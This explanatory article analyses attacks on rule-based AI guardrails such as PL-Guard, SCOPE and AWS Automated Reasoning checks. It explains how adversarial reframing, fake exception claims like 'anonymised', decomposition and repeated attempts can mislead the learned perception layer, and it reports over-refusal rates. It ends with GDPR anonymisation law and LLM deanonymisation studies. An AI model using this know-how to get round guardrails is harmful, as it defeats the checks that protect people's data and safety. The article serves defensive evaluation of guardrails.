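# Misleading the classifier behind a rule: adversarial reframing of rule-based AI guardrails

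## What does a rule-based guardrail do, and which part of it is learned?

A guardrail checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model so that the system as a whole follows a set of rules. Companies put guardrails around chatbots and, increasingly, around AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools to look up a customer, send a file or pay out a refund. The rules may come from data-protection law or company policy. A typical rule is "Do not share personal data outside the company."

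To apply that rule to a file, software must first determine whether the file contains personal data and whether the recipient is outside the company. Checking the recipient is easy because ordinary code can compare the address with a list. Whether the file contains personal data depends on what its contents mean, and in many current designs a machine-learned model decides this.

A rule-based guardrail has two layers. The *rule layer* applies explicit, formal rules to a set of facts and returns a decision. The *perception layer* is the learned model that reads text or actions and supplies those facts. Each fact is a *predicate*, a statement that a rule can use as a condition, such as "this record is personal data". *Predicate grounding* means deciding whether a predicate holds in a given case. Someone who cannot change the rules may still be able to influence the grounding.

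In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) distinguish symbolic guardrails, which run on ordinary program code or logic, from neural guardrails, whose decisions depend on a learned model. Several systems that look rule-based are neural by this definition. NeMo Guardrails lets developers program their own rules but uses language models as judges when it runs them, and ShieldAgent relies on a language model to retrieve and execute its policy checks. Hong and colleagues conclude that such systems can make violations less likely but cannot guarantee that none occur. The same limit applies to a strict logic engine if its inputs come from a model.

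### Rules that command and rules that classify

Researchers who study rules formally call them norms and distinguish two kinds. A regulative norm obliges, permits or forbids something. In deontic logic, the branch of logic for such norms, these are written with the operators O, P and F. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on machines that learn to follow norms, gives the usual equivalences: forbidding *p* means obliging not-*p*, and permitting *p* means there is no obligation to avoid it. Most regulative norms have a condition. For example, F(share | personal data) forbids sharing a record if the record is personal data. A program can process that formula without understanding what "personal" means, as long as it is given a value for the condition.

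Constitutive norms determine whether a rule's condition is met. The philosopher John Searle gave their general form as "X counts as Y in context C". In an example from Alcaraz, leaving a shop with an item without paying for it counts as stealing, in the context that the person is not the shop's manager. *Social rules for agent systems* (2020) gives everyday examples: an electric bike counts as a bike, and pressing the "buy" button in a web shop counts as accepting the terms of sale. "This table counts as personal data" has the same form. Norms of this kind only sort things into categories that other norms then use. As *Legal Requirements Analysis* (2023) points out, they contain no obligation, prohibition or permission.

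Law does a lot of this sorting. *Governing Governance* (2017) reports the view of the logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot that a legal system consists largely of rules that define concepts, with fewer commands. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) also separates the two, defining a normative system as a set of constitutive norms, a set of regulative norms, and a priority relation that decides which norm wins when two conflict.

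Definitions can make a set of rules easier to maintain. Boella and van der Torre illustrate this in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems* with a society in which people fence their fields. Its lawmakers could forbid entering a fenced field, or they could state that a fenced field counts as property and forbid trespass on property. Both codes prohibit exactly the same acts. The second code needs an extra rule, but it lets lawmakers recognise a new form of property without rewriting any of the prohibitions that mention property.

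An exception can also go in either the rule or the definition of its terms. If the lawmakers want fields beside a river to stay open, they can add a permission to enter them or declare that such fields are not property, even when fenced. The drafter of a data policy can likewise write "personal data may leave the company once anonymised" or "anonymised data are not personal data". Both versions depend on an *exception predicate*, which lifts a prohibition when it holds. Common examples are "anonymised" and "authorised". Either way, somebody still has to find out whether the field is beside a river.

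Using one term throughout a policy is tidy but weakens security. If every prohibition refers to "personal data", a single wrong classification disables all of them.

### When messages arrived already classified

Software that follows norms is much older than language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces it from the "social laws" that Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 1995 to the electronic institutions of the 2000s. Social laws are constraints that a designer imposes on a group of software agents. An electronic institution is a virtual environment that allows only interactions that fit its conventions.

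The standard example is the fish auction at Blanes in Catalonia, which Noriega (2007) describes in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*. An auctioneer calls falling prices for each box of fish until a buyer says "mine", which inside the hall counts as a purchase and commits the buyer to pay. In the electronic version, every message has fixed slots for the type of speech act (declare, request, promise), the speaker, the hearer, the time, and the content, which is written in a vocabulary the institution sets in advance. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (2005) explains that builders could give their agents any internal language because the agents shared this framework of valid messages and roles.

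Enforcement was then mechanical. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, built software that all messages between agents must pass through. It represents each activity as a graph, in which the arcs leading out of the current state list the messages that would be valid next, and it blocks all others. A message's type determines whether it is a bid, so nobody has to work out whether "I could probably live with that price" amounts to one, and a participant cannot bid while calling it something else.

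Classification was still a problem, but it had moved to the edge of the system. Noriega lists "grounding conventions" that tie the institution's terms to the physical world, including how buyers prove their identity and how boxes get their labels. At Blanes the auction house, not the fisherman, labels each box with the weight, variety and quality of the fish.

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare older agents with language-model agents on the same task, asking a shop the price of an item. Under FIPA-ACL, an older standard for messages between agents, the buyer's message has a field that marks it as a request, and both sides share a formal vocabulary. A language-model agent asks in an ordinary sentence, and the receiving model infers that the sentence is a request. This is more flexible, since the older agents could not handle anything outside their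 vocabulary. But Bădică and colleagues also find that it brings more ambiguity and more opportunity to embed malicious content that is hard to identify.

The norms loosened in the same way. A classical system would hold an explicit formula obliging agent A to pay a fee if it enters the park, whereas a language-model agent typically has an instruction to respect users' privacy, with what counts as privacy encoded in the model's weights. A rule-based guardrail makes the commands explicit again, but a model still judges what falls under them, and it often bases that judgement on text supplied by the person who wants the permission. At Blanes, this would be like letting the fisherman write the label and having the clerk inspect only the label.

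### PL-Guard, from written policy to decision

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) keeps the two layers separate and prints its rules and prompts in full, so its system is a good example to follow step by step. The system guards a chatbot by checking the user's request and the chatbot's draft answer as a pair.

The first step happens once, before any user arrives. It turns a written policy into a list of predicates and a set of rules in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can carry probabilities. The design allows a language model to do this translation. For the experiments the researchers wrote the policies by hand with help from GPT-5.5 and checked them manually, in four versions with between 4 and 24 predicates. The smallest version asks whether the request is harmful, whether the response gives harmful instructions, whether the response refuses, and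 whether the request mentions a sensitive topic in a benign context. This is its rule against harmful answers:

```
unsafe_compliance_actionable_harm :-
    request_is_harmful,
    response_provides_harmful_instructions.
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The chatbot has complied unsafely if the request is harmful and the response provides harmful instructions. A second rule detects over-refusal, which occurs if the request is benign and the response refuses it.

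When a request comes in, the base model drafts an answer. The grounding step follows, and here the perception layer does its work. For each predicate, a language model receives the user's request, the draft answer, and the predicate's name with a one-sentence description. The prompt asks whether the predicate is true and demands a single word, True or False. PL-Guard doesn't wait for the word. It reads off the probability that the model assigns to True as the next token, qT, and the probability that it assigns to False, qF, and rescales them so that they sum to one:

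p = qT / (qT + qF)

If the model gives 0.60 to True and 0.20 to False, with the rest spread over other words, then p = 0.75. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 also give p = 0.75, because the rescaling keeps only the model's preference between the two words and discards how much probability it gave either one. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are uncalibrated, meaning that predicates with a score of 0.75 need not be true in three cases out of four.

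The ProbLog solver treats the scores as probabilities of independent facts and computes a probability for each rule. If a rule joins two conditions with "and", its probability is the product of the two conditions' probabilities. In one published example, a user asks how to blow up a balloon and gets a refusal. The grounding model assigns 0.867 to "the response refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". Their product is about 0.54, and the solver returns 0.539 for over-refusal.

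A threshold of 0.5 converts the rule probabilities into one of three actions, with safety taking priority:

- If any rule for unsafe compliance is above the threshold, the recommendation is to refuse or rewrite.
- Failing that, if a rule for over-refusal is above it, the recommendation is to answer helpfully.
- Otherwise the draft stands.

The balloon question scored 0.250 for unsafe compliance and 0.539 for over-refusal, so the system recommended answering it. PL-Guard uses the strongest rule in each group because combining the rules could turn several low probabilities into a high one. Eight independent rules at 0.1 each would give a combined probability of 0.57, enough to trigger a refusal even though the evidence for each rule is weak.

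Finally, the base model receives the recommendation and the rule probabilities and writes the final answer. It may follow the recommendation only in part or ignore it, and Chatterji and colleagues want future work to evaluate this repair step separately. So the learned parts of PL-Guard are the grounding and the final writing, plus the translation of the policy if a model does it. The rules, the solver and the threshold are fixed and can be inspected.

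If the response predicate in the rule above scores 0.9, the rule stops firing once the request predicate drops below about 0.56. If both score 0.7, the product is 0.49 and the guardrail does nothing, even though the model rates each condition as more likely true than false. An attacker can therefore sometimes get past the rule by slightly lowering one of the two scores, without getting the model to classify a harmful request as harmless.

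Like PL-Guard, *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, October 2026) compiles a written policy into predicates, which small, cheap language models answer. Ordinary functions handle counting and text extraction, and Python code combines the results, so that one answer can determine which question comes next. The model that grounds a predicate receives only the question and the text it applies to, not the policy, so the question must include any definition or exception that matters. If the wording falls short, the predicate no longer tracks the clause it is supposed to transcribe, which Mazza and Levi call *local drift*. They distinguish this from *global drift*, in which the program as a whole lacks a predicate or mishandles the interaction between clauses.

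### What the attacker controls

Hong and colleagues use "security requirement" for a constraint on how a system behaves in the presence of an adversary, and "safety requirement" for one that concerns accidents. A rule such as "refunds above $50 require approval" can be both, because either an honest mistake or a fraudster can break it. An error rate on ordinary requests measures how often the perception layer makes mistakes by chance, but not how often it would fail against an attacker who searches for wording that misleads it.

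The attacker is a user, or anyone else whose text reaches the system. The attacker chooses the wording of each request, including any claims or documents in it, and the order in which requests arrive. Control over the order allows *decomposition*, which means splitting a forbidden task into parts that are each permitted. The attacker cannot edit the rules, the solver or the threshold, and cannot retrain the model. In PL-Guard, the attacker's text still reaches the perception layer directly, because the grounding prompt contains the user's request word for word.

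*Adversarial reframing* means changing how a situation is described or presented, but not what is done, so that a predicate is grounded wrongly. For example, if a user calls a customer table anonymised when it still contains the customers' names, the same data leave the company as before. Removing the names would not be reframing, because it would change what is done.

Reframing is easy to confuse with exploiting a gap in a rule. Alcaraz studies gaps as *norm avoidance*, in which an agent formally obeys a norm while defeating its purpose, for instance by deliberately triggering an exception. Dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly, it seems, because dog owners were allowed out for walks. The people who adopted for that reason really did have dogs, so the exception applied to them as written. Someone without a dog who carried an empty lead to pass as an owner would be reframing.

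One way to tell the two apart is to imagine giving the rule layer the true facts. If it would then block the act, the perception layer was at fault and the attack was reframing; otherwise, the rule has a gap and needs redrafting. Redrafting does little against the empty lead unless the new rule relies on something harder to fake. Real failures can combine both faults. In one privacy request that PL-Guard let through, the harm scores were low and the policy also had no predicate for authorisation.

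The *attack surface* of a guardrail is the set of ways in which an attacker can get a forbidden act permitted. Any guardrail can shrink its attack surface by refusing more requests, and one that refuses everything has no attack surface but is useless. Comparisons between guardrails must therefore hold constant the rate of *false blocks*, the legitimate requests that a guardrail refuses. For example, lowering PL-Guard's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would force an attacker to push the scores much further down, but it would also make the system refuse the balloon question, which scores 0.250 for unsafe compliance.

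## How can a correct rule give a wrong permission?

XSTest is a benchmark of 450 prompts, 250 safe and 200 unsafe, that tests whether a chatbot refuses the right requests. One of the unsafe prompts asks about obtaining another person's official record. When Chatterji and colleagues ran it through PL-Guard, the system let the chatbot's answer stand. They published the scores that the grounding model gave to the four predicates:

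- the request is harmful: 0.060
- the response provides harmful instructions: 0.107
- the response refuses: 0.531
- the request mentions a sensitive topic in a benign context: 0.469

The rule against harmful answers multiplies the two harm scores (0.060 × 0.107) to give about 0.006, far below the threshold of 0.5. The over-refusal rule multiplies the other two scores to give 0.249, which is also too low to trigger it. PL-Guard therefore recommended keeping the draft, and the final answer directed the user to the appropriate government office.

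Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ProbLog drew consistent inferences from the facts it received, but that the predicates failed to capture the privacy risk. They suggest adding predicates for third-party records, for the user's authorisation, and for whether an answer helps someone carry out a procedure. They also admit that XSTest's "unsafe" label is debatable, since sending someone to an authorised government channel is arguably safe. The model that graded the answers was given that label and counted this answer as a failure.

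So the case is weak evidence that PL-Guard gives dangerous answers, but it shows how little the rule layer can do with bad inputs. Even if the grounding model had assigned a probability of 1 to the request being harmful, the rule would have reached only 0.107.

SCOPE, the policy compiler by Mazza and Levi, automates this kind of diagnosis while it builds a program. After a wrong verdict, a language model replays the program's code on the recorded predicate answers and works out which answers would have had to differ for the verdict to be right. In the privacy case, both harm scores would have had to be much higher. The model then reads the text that those predicates received and decides whether the fault is in the wording of a predicate or in the code that combines the predicates.

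### Rules with "and", rules with "or"

Suppose a company blocks a file if it contains personal data, the recipient is outside the company, and the customer has not consented. All three conditions must hold for the rule to fire, so an attacker needs to falsify only one of them. If the perception layer misses condition i with probability ei, and the misses are independent, a rule with k required conditions fails with probability

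1 − (1 − e1)(1 − e2)…(1 − ek)

If a rule blocks an action only when the perception layer detects all three of its conditions, and each condition has an independent 10% chance of being missed, the rule will permit 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of violations.

Now suppose the company blocks any file that contains a name, an email address or an account number. If a file contains all three, detecting any one of them is enough, and the rule fails only if the perception layer misses every one:

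e1 × e2 × … × ek

With the same 10% error rate, the failure rate is 0.001. This lower rate depends on all the conditions being present. If the file contains only account numbers, the failure rate returns to 0.1.

The "or" rule looks far safer, but it is also far more likely to block harmless files. Suppose the perception layer also has a 10% chance of seeing a condition that is not there. For a file that meets none of the conditions, the two rules swap places:

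| The rule blocks if | Violation missed, independent errors | Violation missed, one shared error | False block, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three conditions hold | 0.271 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| any of the three holds | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.271 |

Changing "and" to "or" in a rule makes an attack harder, partly because the guardrail then refuses more. It also changes what the policy prohibits, so a drafter often has to keep the "and". For example, a rule about sending personal data outside the company has to require both that the data is personal and that it is leaving the company.

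PL-Guard's policies combine the two forms. The version with 16 predicates has eight rules against harmful answers. Each rule requires one condition about the request and one about the response, but any of the eight can trigger a refusal. In tests on XSTest, 2.0% of the unsafe prompts got harmful answers under the smallest policy, which has a single harm rule, compared with 0.5% under the 16-predicate version. Over-refusal also fell slightly, from 16.4% to 14.4%. Using 24 predicates changed neither figure. This is mildly encouraging for detailed policies, but there were only 200 unsafe prompts, so the drop in harmful answers amounts to three.

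The eight rules also overlap because they use only three predicates about harmful content in the response. One of these, whether the response gives steps or tactics, appears in four rules, so a single mistake about it weakens half the policy.

Multiplying scores can also keep a prohibition from triggering even when the model scores every condition as likely. In the earlier example, two scores of 0.7 gave a product of 0.49, just below the 0.5 threshold. To reach 0.5, two equal scores must each be at least 0.71, three must be at least 0.79, and four at least 0.84. Each condition that a drafter adds to a prohibition therefore reduces how far an attacker has to lower the scores.

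The product is also correct only if the conditions are independent. If two statements each have a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. Harmful requests and harmful answers tend to occur together, so the product, 0.49, is probably too low. Dependence would not have mattered in the privacy case, because the joint probability cannot exceed the lower of the two scores, 0.060.

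### When one mistake affects every predicate

PL-Guard uses the same model to evaluate every predicate on the same text. If a misleading description makes the model miss all three conditions together in 10% of cases, both kinds of rule fail with probability 0.1. If the misses were independent, the probability would be 0.271 for the "and" rule and 0.001 for the "or" rule, so missing the conditions together makes the "and" rule less likely to fail and the "or" rule a hundred times more likely to. Extra ways to detect a violation help only to the extent that the same description does not defeat them all.

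The closest measurements of how correlated such errors are in practice come from models that grade or classify text with no attacker involved. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

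Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into a number of effective votes. For k models the formula is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine models and φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The same correlation would make an "or" rule considerably less reliable. Suppose the perception layer misses each of two conditions 10% of the time. It would miss both 1% of the time if the errors were independent, but 4.5% of the time if their correlation were 0.391. This is only a rough guide, because Kohli measured different models answering one question, whereas PL-Guard has one model answer several questions.

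*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) comes closer to that situation because it examines how one model scores several traits of the same essay. Graders are prone to a "halo" effect, in which scores for separate traits move together. The median halo among the models was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, while the human raters ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. These values vary a lot with the method of calibration, and the study does not resolve how the models compare with humans. But they suggest that a model's answers about different predicates are related but not identical. An attacker would look for descriptions that push all of those answers in the same direction.

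Using a different kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two commercial "decision models" and found that the two kinds made correlated errors too. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models. Having a model check its own work adds a further risk. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake itself. In the PL-Guard experiments, the same language model, Phi-3, drafted the answers and grounded the predicates about them. If Phi-3 misunderstands a harmful request and answers it, it may well misunderstand the request again when it checks the answer.

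### Why exceptions attract attack

An attacker who wants to hide an ordinary condition has to make the model overlook something in its input, such as the names in a customer file. An exception predicate, such as "authorised" or "anonymised", is easier to fake because the attacker only has to add a claim, and the evidence against the claim is often outside that input, such as in a permissions database. One false exception lifts the prohibition, however certain the model is about the rule's other conditions.

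In a probabilistic system, an exception can defeat a rule even when the model rates it as less likely than not to apply. For example, a rule might forbid sharing a record if it is personal data, the recipient is external, and the user is not authorised. If the model gives the first two conditions 0.95 each and "authorised" 0.45, the probability of "not authorised" is 0.55, and the rule as a whole scores 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.55 ≈ 0.496. If the system blocks sharing only at 0.5 or above, it will release the record.

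Each additional exception gives the attacker another chance. If a policy has five exceptions and the perception layer wrongly applies each one 5% of the time, at least one error will occur in about 23% of cases, assuming the errors are independent. Deleting exceptions is rarely an option, because it would block legitimate users who rely on them.

PL-Guard avoids the most direct version of this problem because none of its harm rules contains an exception and safety takes priority. A high score for "benign context" therefore cannot cancel a harm rule that is above the threshold. But the grounding model still scores whether a request is harmful, and an innocent explanation can lower that score, so the explanation can act as an exception even though no harm rule contains one.

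### Average error and repeated attempts

A low error rate on ordinary requests does not limit the losses that an attacker can cause. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, put this in a simple formula. Let α be the share of uses that come from an adversary, σ the probability that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the minimum loss when that happens. If no use has a negative loss, the expected loss per use is at least

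α × σ × λ

For example, if one use in 1,000 is an attack, half of attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $20,000, the expected loss is at least $10 per use. This holds even if the guard makes almost no mistakes on ordinary traffic.

Retrying raises σ. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in T attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^T

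A 5% chance of success per attempt becomes a 64% chance of at least one success after 20 independent attempts. Even with the "or" rule's failure rate of 0.001, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would get past it at least once 63% of the time.

Real attempts are not independent, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, warns that the cumulative risk depends on how closely the attempts are related. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every forbidden act has a 5% chance of getting through on each attempt, or that 5% of forbidden acts always get through and the rest never do. After 20 attempts at each act, the attacker would have succeeded with 64% of them in the first case but only 5% in the second. A test that tries each act once cannot distinguish the two cases. Learning from failure also doesn't always help the attacker. In early tests reported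 in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacking model that adapted over ten turns did no better than independent repetitions of its first turn.

An attacker's options also depend on whether the perception layer gives the same answer to the same input. Mazza and Levi ran several models five times on matching a user's message to items on a dashboard. GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 37% of the cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26%. Two open-weight models running SCOPE's compiled programs did so on 5–7%. If the model is unstable, an attacker may succeed just by sending the same request again. The attacker has to find new wording to get past a stable model, but any wording that works will probably keep working.

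Security therefore depends on the *worst-case error*, which is how often an attacker can find, within the available attempts, a description that gets a forbidden act permitted.

### What an external solver removes

In many chatbots, developers write the rules into the prompt and the model applies them, with no separate rule layer. The model can misjudge the facts, but it can also fail to apply the rules to facts it has judged correctly.

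*Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2025) studies this second kind of failure. It models rule-following as inference with statements of the form "if P and Q, then R". Correct inference has three properties: established facts stay established, every rule whose conditions hold takes effect, and no conclusion appears without support. Xue and colleagues prove that a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can follow such rules, but that an attacker's input can make it violate each property. They caution that the link between this theory and large language models is only correlational, and that the theory covers rules given in a prompt, not those a model learns in safety training.

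An external solver prevents this kind of attack. A correctly built solver does not drop facts or skip rules, and it receives only scores or truth values, not the user's text, so no wording can make it ignore a prohibition.

The solver's guarantee covers only what follows from its inputs. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), the inputs are logical formulas that a language model translated from ordinary text. Reversing a "greater than" sign can change what a formula means while the solver returns the same verdict. Singh and colleagues show that if a faithful and an unfaithful translation produce the same verdict, any check based only on the verdict does no better than chance at telling them apart.

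They then trained a language model to compare each translation with the original text. It scored 0.961 on AUROC, which measures how reliably it ranks faithful translations above unfaithful ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is a large improvement, but the main test used translators' ordinary mistakes. The checker is also a learned model, so an attacker could try to mislead it too. Misleading both models may or may not be much harder than misleading one.

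Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a guardrail of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a company that grants parental leave to full-time employees who have worked there for more than 12 months. An employee tells the chatbot that they work full time and have been there for 18 months, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. Language models translate the exchange into values for the policy's variables, and a solver confirms that the answer follows from the rule. AWS states that the translation may contain errors, and advises developers to look for the problem there if the rules are right but a result is still unexpected.

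The system has several models translate the same text and uses the share that agree as a confidence score. This should catch ambiguous wording and occasional slips. It protects less against errors the models share, because models misled by the same description can all give the same wrong translation. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

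The translators may all agree on what a sentence means even though the sentence is false. They could all correctly record an employee's false claim of 18 months of service, and the solver would then reason from that number. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the checks validate "exactly what you send them", including manipulated content. It gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The system might find this valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake. AWS has since added a workflow (June 2026) that refines variable descriptions, which should make ambiguous translations less common but cannot reveal whether a user is lying.

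### Shrinking or shifting the attack surface

If an external solver prevents one kind of attack, some attackers will give up and others will switch to misdescribing the facts. Whether the solver has made the system more secure depends on how many can switch successfully.

A change to a guardrail *shrinks* the attack surface if an attacker can get fewer forbidden acts permitted than before, across all methods. It *shifts* the attack surface if it blocks one method but the attacker can use other methods to get just as many permitted. Both definitions assume that the attacker knows about the change and has as many attempts as before, and that the rate of false blocks stays the same.

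On XSTest, a model that judged whole answers against the written policy let through harmful answers to 6.0% of unsafe prompts, compared with 0.5% for PL-Guard, but it over-refused only 5.2% of safe prompts, compared with 14.4%. Putting the policy in the chatbot's prompt eliminated harmful answers but over-refused 33.2% of safe prompts. The three methods strike different compromises between safety and usefulness. The results do not establish that PL-Guard has a smaller attack surface than the judge, because PL-Guard also refused more safe prompts, and XSTest's fixed list of prompts does not adapt to the guardrail.

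Suppose instead that a tester holds false blocks at 5% and gives an attacker 20 attempts at each of 100 forbidden acts. Without a solver, the attacker succeeds with 40 of them: 15 by disrupting how the model applies the rules and 25 by misdescribing the facts. The developer then adds a solver, which stops the first method. If the attacker can still achieve all 15 of those acts by misdescribing the facts, the total stays at 40 and the attack surface has only shifted. If none of them can be achieved that way, the total falls to 25 and the attack surface has shrunk. If nine can, the total is 34, so the solver has prevented six acts and blocking the other nine now depends on the perception layer.

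## What happens when identifying data are described as anonymised?

Suppose a company gives its AI agent one rule, that personal data may not leave the organisation unless it is anonymised. An employee asks the agent to email a customer table to an outside consultant. The rule allows this only if the table is anonymised, and the perception layer has to judge whether it is.

The word "anonymised" can reach the perception layer through the employee's request, such as one for "the anonymised customer table", or through the file name. A column description may also list the customer number as "hashed", meaning that a program has replaced it with a scrambled code. If the grounding prompt includes any of this text, the model can treat it as evidence that the exception applies. That is usually sensible because most people who call a file anonymised believe it is, but anyone can rename a file, whether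 or not its data are anonymised.

The label "anonymised" is unreliable even when nobody is trying to mislead the classifier. Most datasets described as anonymised are really *pseudonymised*, according to *Recital 26, the Digital Omnibus and why deidentification statements are becoming inevitable*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. This means that codes replace the names, and someone keeps the information that links the codes to people.

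### Why the file does not contain the answer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people who are identified or identifiable. Under Recital 26, part of the regulation's preamble, a person is identifiable if the data holder or someone else could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". Any assessment of this must consider the cost, the time required and the available technology. Information that does not relate to an identifiable person is anonymous, and the regulation does not apply to it.

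The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's data-protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, define identifying someone as distinguishing them from other people so that they can be treated differently. This does not require a name. In one example, several websites tell an advertising company which pages each visitor viewed, using a code derived from the visitor's device. The company never receives a name or email address, but the visitors are identifiable because it uses the code to follow each of them across the sites and choose adverts for them. A "hashed" customer number could identify someone in the same way.

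The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EU Court of Justice confirmed this in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a random 33-digit code, and only the SRB could match the codes to the people who had commented.

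The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for EU institutions, argued that the comments were personal data for everyone because the matching information existed. The court disagreed. The comments were personal data for the SRB but might not be for Deloitte, provided Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other data. If Deloitte later passed the comments to someone who could identify the commenters, the comments would be personal data for that transfer and for the new recipient.

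Even if the comments were anonymous for Deloitte, the SRB would still have had some duties. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data applied when it collected the comments, which were personal data at that point. A single "anonymised" flag that switches off every privacy rule would therefore be a mistake.

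Whether the data are personal also depends on the consultant's contract. If the consultant analyses the customer table on the company's behalf, then under the EDPB's guidelines the company's perspective determines the data's status, so they remain personal data for both. If the consultant is independent and decides how to use the data, their status depends on the consultant's own ability to identify people. A change of contract could therefore make the predicate true or false without any change to the file.

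The statement "this table is anonymised" is incomplete unless it specifies for whom and at what date. The date matters because new technology or a data leak can make people identifiable again. A model that receives only the file lacks the information needed to judge whether the data are anonymous, however well it understands the contents.

EU law may soon specify when pseudonymised data count as personal data. In October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position that would add an article on this while keeping the current definition of personal data, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The European Commission's earlier proposal also made whether data are personal depend on who holds them. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* criticises that proposal because a company could treat coded records as outside the law even though another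 company in its supply chain could identify the people in them.

### One unique customer

Suppose the company has removed the names from its table, leaving these seven invented records:

| Record | Postcode | Birth year | Job | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4101 | 1984 | Teacher | 0 |
| 2 | 4101 | 1984 | Teacher | 1 |
| 3 | 4101 | 1991 | Nurse | 2 |
| 4 | 4101 | 1991 | Nurse | 2 |
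| 5 | 4102 | 1984 | Nurse | 0 |
| 6 | 4102 | 1984 | Nurse | 1 |
| 7 | 4101 | 1984 | Nurse | 4 |

Record 7's postcode, birth year and job each appear in other records, and so does each pair of these values. But only record 7 describes a nurse born in 1984 who lives in postcode 4101. Anyone who knows that a particular person fits this description and is in the table can see that that person missed four payments.

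*k-anonymity* measures this risk. The columns that an outsider might already know are called quasi-identifiers, and here they are the postcode, birth year and job. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k records. This table has k = 1 because no other record shares record 7's combination. If the company replaces both "Teacher" and "Nurse" with "Public services", record 7 matches records 1 and 2, and k rises to 2, but the consultant can no longer compare teachers with nurses.

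Even when k is low, a recipient may not be able to name anyone. If 40 nurses born in 1984 live in that postcode, a consultant who doesn't know which of them are customers could not tell whom record 7 describes, but a neighbour who knows that the nurse next door is a customer might.

A higher k does not prove that the data are anonymous either. In the revised table, records 3 and 4 look the same, and both customers missed two payments. Anyone who knows a customer born in 1991 in postcode 4101 therefore learns about the missed payments without working out which record is theirs.

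The result also depends on which columns count as quasi-identifiers. The EDPB has a similar criterion, No Record Isolation, which requires that no combination of values in the data be unique to one person. If missed payments count too, five of the seven records are still unique after the change. Failing this criterion doesn't prove that the data aren't anonymous, but the company then has to examine whether those records allow anyone to single out a customer.

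The EDPB's other two criteria are whether someone could link the records to other data and whether they could infer something meaningful about an individual. A file can fail the inference criterion without containing any individual records. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that it has six engineers and that five of them form a team costing €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

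A dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. Unless the company separates record 7 from the rest, it has to treat the whole table as containing personal data.

### Language models make identification cheaper

Removing names used to give people some practical protection, because identifying them from the remaining details took skill and time. Several studies from 2026 show that language-model agents now do much of this work cheaply.

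*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts and asked an agent with web search to identify the person. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

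In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When set so that 99% of its guesses were right, their system found 45.1% of the matches. An older method, adapted from an attack on Netflix film ratings, found 0.1%.

These people had not hidden their identities, so they were probably easier to find than most. Success also depended heavily on how much each person had written. When the researchers split Reddit users' film comments into two profiles and tried to match them, they found only 2.8% of the matches at 99% precision (meaning 99% of their guesses were right). At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common, but 48.1% of those with ten or more.

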